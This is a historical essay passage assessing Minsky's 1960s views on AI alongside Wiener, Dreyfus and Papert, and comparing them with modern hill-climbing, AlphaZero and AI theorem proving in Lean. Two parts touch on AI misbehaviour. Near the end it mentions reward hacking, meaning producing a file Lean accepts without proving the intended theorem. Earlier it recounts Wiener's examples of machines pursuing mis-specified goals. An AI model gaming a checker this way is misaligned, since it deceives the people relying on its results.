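"Steps" contains hardly any forecasts. Minsky wrote that the world was on the threshold of an era "quite possibly dominated" by intelligent problem-solving machines, but he gave no date and added that guessing about the future wasn't his purpose.

Minsky made a bolder prediction elsewhere in 1961, quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early predictions about AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy: "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." Minsky added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. The mention of Simon suggests that the statement comes from the discussion on 22 March, though Minsky could have made it on another occasion. If it does come from that discussion, it is part of his remarks there, which are otherwise hard to find.

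Minsky also spoke up at Pierce's lecture, later in the same series. He said that the IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, was already solving problems ten times as hard as those it had solved two or three years earlier. He would bet that with the right program it could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. He doubted that a 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. Pierce called these "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

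The last of these ideas looks hopeless for the kind of program that works today. A 704 could do roughly 12,000 arithmetic operations a second. A fairly small language model, with ten billion adjustable settings, needs about 20 billion operations to produce one word, which would take a 704 about 19 days. A program that needs far fewer operations may exist, but nobody has found one.

Around 1964, Minsky wrote that only a shortage of qualified effort and the limitations of the machines were holding the field back. The main difficulty was the time it took to build machinery, or even write programs, to test an idea. He was right about the machines, but he left out data. Today's language models learn from far more text than anybody could read in a lifetime, and hardly any of it was in a form a 1960s computer could use.

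In 1967 Minsky wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he expected this by the 1990s, and he was wrong.

Minsky probably never made his best-known forecast. In Life magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Other researchers complained that Darrach had invented quotations, and the article calls Alan Turing "Ronald". MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, addressed to the Pentagon's research agency, also concedes that on tasks requiring an understanding of space, time or people's desires, programs "hardly approach the competence of a small child". The laboratory would be unlikely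 to tell a sponsor this if it expected a machine with an average adult's intelligence by 1978.

### Was everybody so optimistic?

Many of the founders of AI expected rapid progress. Mitchell quotes the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, whose organizers thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in about 1978. But most early publications gave no timetable, and Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

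The earliest survey Muehlhauser found dates from 1972. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* takes this as a sign that extreme optimism was confined to the field's very early days. The largest group expected such machines after 2022, which now looks like the best of the three answers.

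Minsky's expertise may not have helped him much in predicting when AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 such predictions and found that they couldn't tell the experts' from the amateurs'. Both groups most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

### Wiener's warning

The imaginary visitor in "Steps" also hears that intelligent machines must be restrained, in case they overwhelm people by force, persuasion or terrible truths. Minsky asked whether the few programs that existed justified so much interest, "let alone deep concern", and answered that they did. But he didn't explain what people should be concerned about, apart from a brief worry that the values of a machine that rewards itself might drift.

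Norbert Wiener, a discussant in the same lecture series, had already rejected the comforting idea that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, 1960). His example was IBM's checkers program, which could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. Wiener thought the program had escaped its maker's full control. This goes too far, because Samuel could still switch the computer off even if he always lost to the program.

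Wiener had a better argument about speed. A machine's owner has to know that something is going wrong to stop it in time, and a fast machine may finish before he has worked out what it is doing. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The example is a little unrealistic, because most owners would notice the unsold bottles sooner.

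Wiener's other, more serious example was a machine that learned when to launch a nuclear attack. It would have to practice on war games, since enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. Wiener concluded that people had better be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really desired.

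Minsky was asking how to get a machine to reach a difficult goal at all. That problem was more urgent than Wiener's in 1961, but every advance on it increases the urgency of Wiener's problem.

### Dreyfus and Papert

Dreyfus thought neither problem would become urgent soon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition kept running into unexpected difficulty after early success. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Gelernter had predicted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they weren't. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and mainly learned how hard it was. Dreyfus said that by the field's definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the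 moon.

In Dreyfus's explanation, a chess player who says "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended" hasn't checked every piece in turn. The player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, and only then starts "counting out" the possible moves. Programs could only count out, which fails when there are too many possibilities. Dreyfus concluded that significant progress beyond this would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

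In a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Minsky's MIT colleague Seymour Papert (1968) objected that the failure of one method doesn't show that every method will fail. He also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what one with a million times the capacity might do. He answered the charge of stagnation by comparing the field to aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole airplanes and their successors solved narrow technical problems, which an outsider could mistake for a lack of progress. Papert also enjoyed reporting that a machine had beaten Dreyfus at chess while his paper was in press.

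Dreyfus was the better judge of the programs. Muehlhauser expected little from Dreyfus's paper but found its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Even MIT admitted, in its proposal to ARPA, that work on general problem solvers had made substantial progress in managing subgoals but hadn't got very far with other basic problems. But Papert was right about the inference, since the machines that now translate and play chess are digital computers, though with vastly more capacity and different programs.

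### Has hill-climbing failed on hard problems?

Developers train nearly all of today's leading AI systems by a form of hill-climbing, which is the clearest case against "Steps". In the first stage of training a language model, a program scores the model's guesses at the next word in a passage, changes billions of the model's settings slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

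Minsky had assumed that the climber could try settings and measure the score but had no formula connecting them, so it couldn't use calculus. With a billion settings, it might need a billion trials to choose the direction of one step. The builders of a neural network do have the formula. A method called backpropagation works backwards through it and finds the slope for every setting at once, using only about as much computation as a few trials. This also solves much of the credit assignment problem inside the network, because each slope measures how a small change in that setting would affect the error.

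Developers also avoid the mesas, the flat regions where small changes make no difference. A network's setting can change by a millionth, whereas Friedberg's machine had to swap whole instructions. The score changes smoothly too, so a model that raises the probability it gives the correct word from 1% to 1.1% scores slightly better, even though it is still nearly always wrong. Minsky had allowed for something like this when he wrote that hill-climbing "might still be feasible with a different heuristic connection", meaning a different way of deciding which attempts are close to one another.

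Minsky was right that minor peaks weren't the main obstacle, since large networks seldom get stuck on bad ones. Mesas are still a problem when developers reward a model only for correct final answers. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore start with a model that has already learned a lot from text and succeeds at least occasionally. This is close to Minsky's advice that a machine should practice on easier problems first.

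### Did search guided by learning succeed?

Machines met the predictions for chess first, with little use of learning. Wiener reported in 1960 that some of his friends expected master-level play in 10 to 25 years, and a machine called Belle earned a master's rating in 1983. The machine world champion that Simon had predicted did not come until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second. Experts did much of the tuning of how Deep Blue judged positions.

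Google DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) was much closer to what Minsky had in mind. It learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores those moves. In Dreyfus's terms, the network does the zeroing in and the search does the counting out, and both run on digital computers.

DeepMind then used a similar method for mathematics, with proofs written in Lean, a programming language that checks every step. Minsky's account of search starts from a reliable test for a right answer, which Lean supplies. DeepMind's system performed at silver-medal level on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Lean FRO, which develops the language, lists the resulting Nature paper among its milestones for November 2025. Its milestones for January 2026 include proofs that people and AI systems found together for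 previously open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 major open problems, and it solved or made progress on 372. It solved 63% of those 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Minsky was willing to excuse some failures in a heuristic program. This model's failure rate was high, at more than 90%, but mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either.

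Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, in which the model wrote very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or pieces of words. Blind search could not have produced these results with that much computing.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to read the statement. Its example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone who forgets that Lean's natural numbers include zero will write a false statement, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept it as a statement but won't accept any proof of it.

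Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. As of mid-November, nobody had finished the necessary tests on many of the others, such as confirming that the code compiles and that its statement matches the paper's. Xena saw no reason to expect failures, but mentioned that some people distrust Lean verification because AI systems "reward hack", which means earning a reward without doing what their makers wanted. This is Wiener's problem on a small scale, because writing a file that Lean accepts is not quite the same purpose as proving the theorem.

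These results refute Dreyfus's claim that digital computers couldn't get far beyond counting out. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who have serious worries about how people will use the technology, call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). But theorem proving is unusually well defined, so success at it doesn't show that machines have the everyday understanding described as missing in the MIT proposal, or that they think as people do, which was Simon's question.

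### Does intelligence need many mechanisms?

Minsky never gave up this idea. In an interview with PBS's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he said that researchers "mustn't look for a magic bullet". He wanted 20 or 30 ways to solve different kinds of problems, with a sort of manager to recognize each problem and choose the method.

OpenAI's results cover most broad areas of mathematics, and specialists don't seem to have needed to write a separate set of heuristics for each. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, describes a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving. It translated zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input. He said nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

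This is strong evidence against Minsky's view as advice to builders, but weaker evidence against it as a description of what they have built. The working systems combine a network with proof checkers, search or other programs, and developers train the network in several stages. A single network may also contain many different methods learned in training, with something like a manager to choose among them. "Steps" allows for this, suggesting that plain hill-climbing on one level might sometimes look like sudden jumps of "insight" on another.
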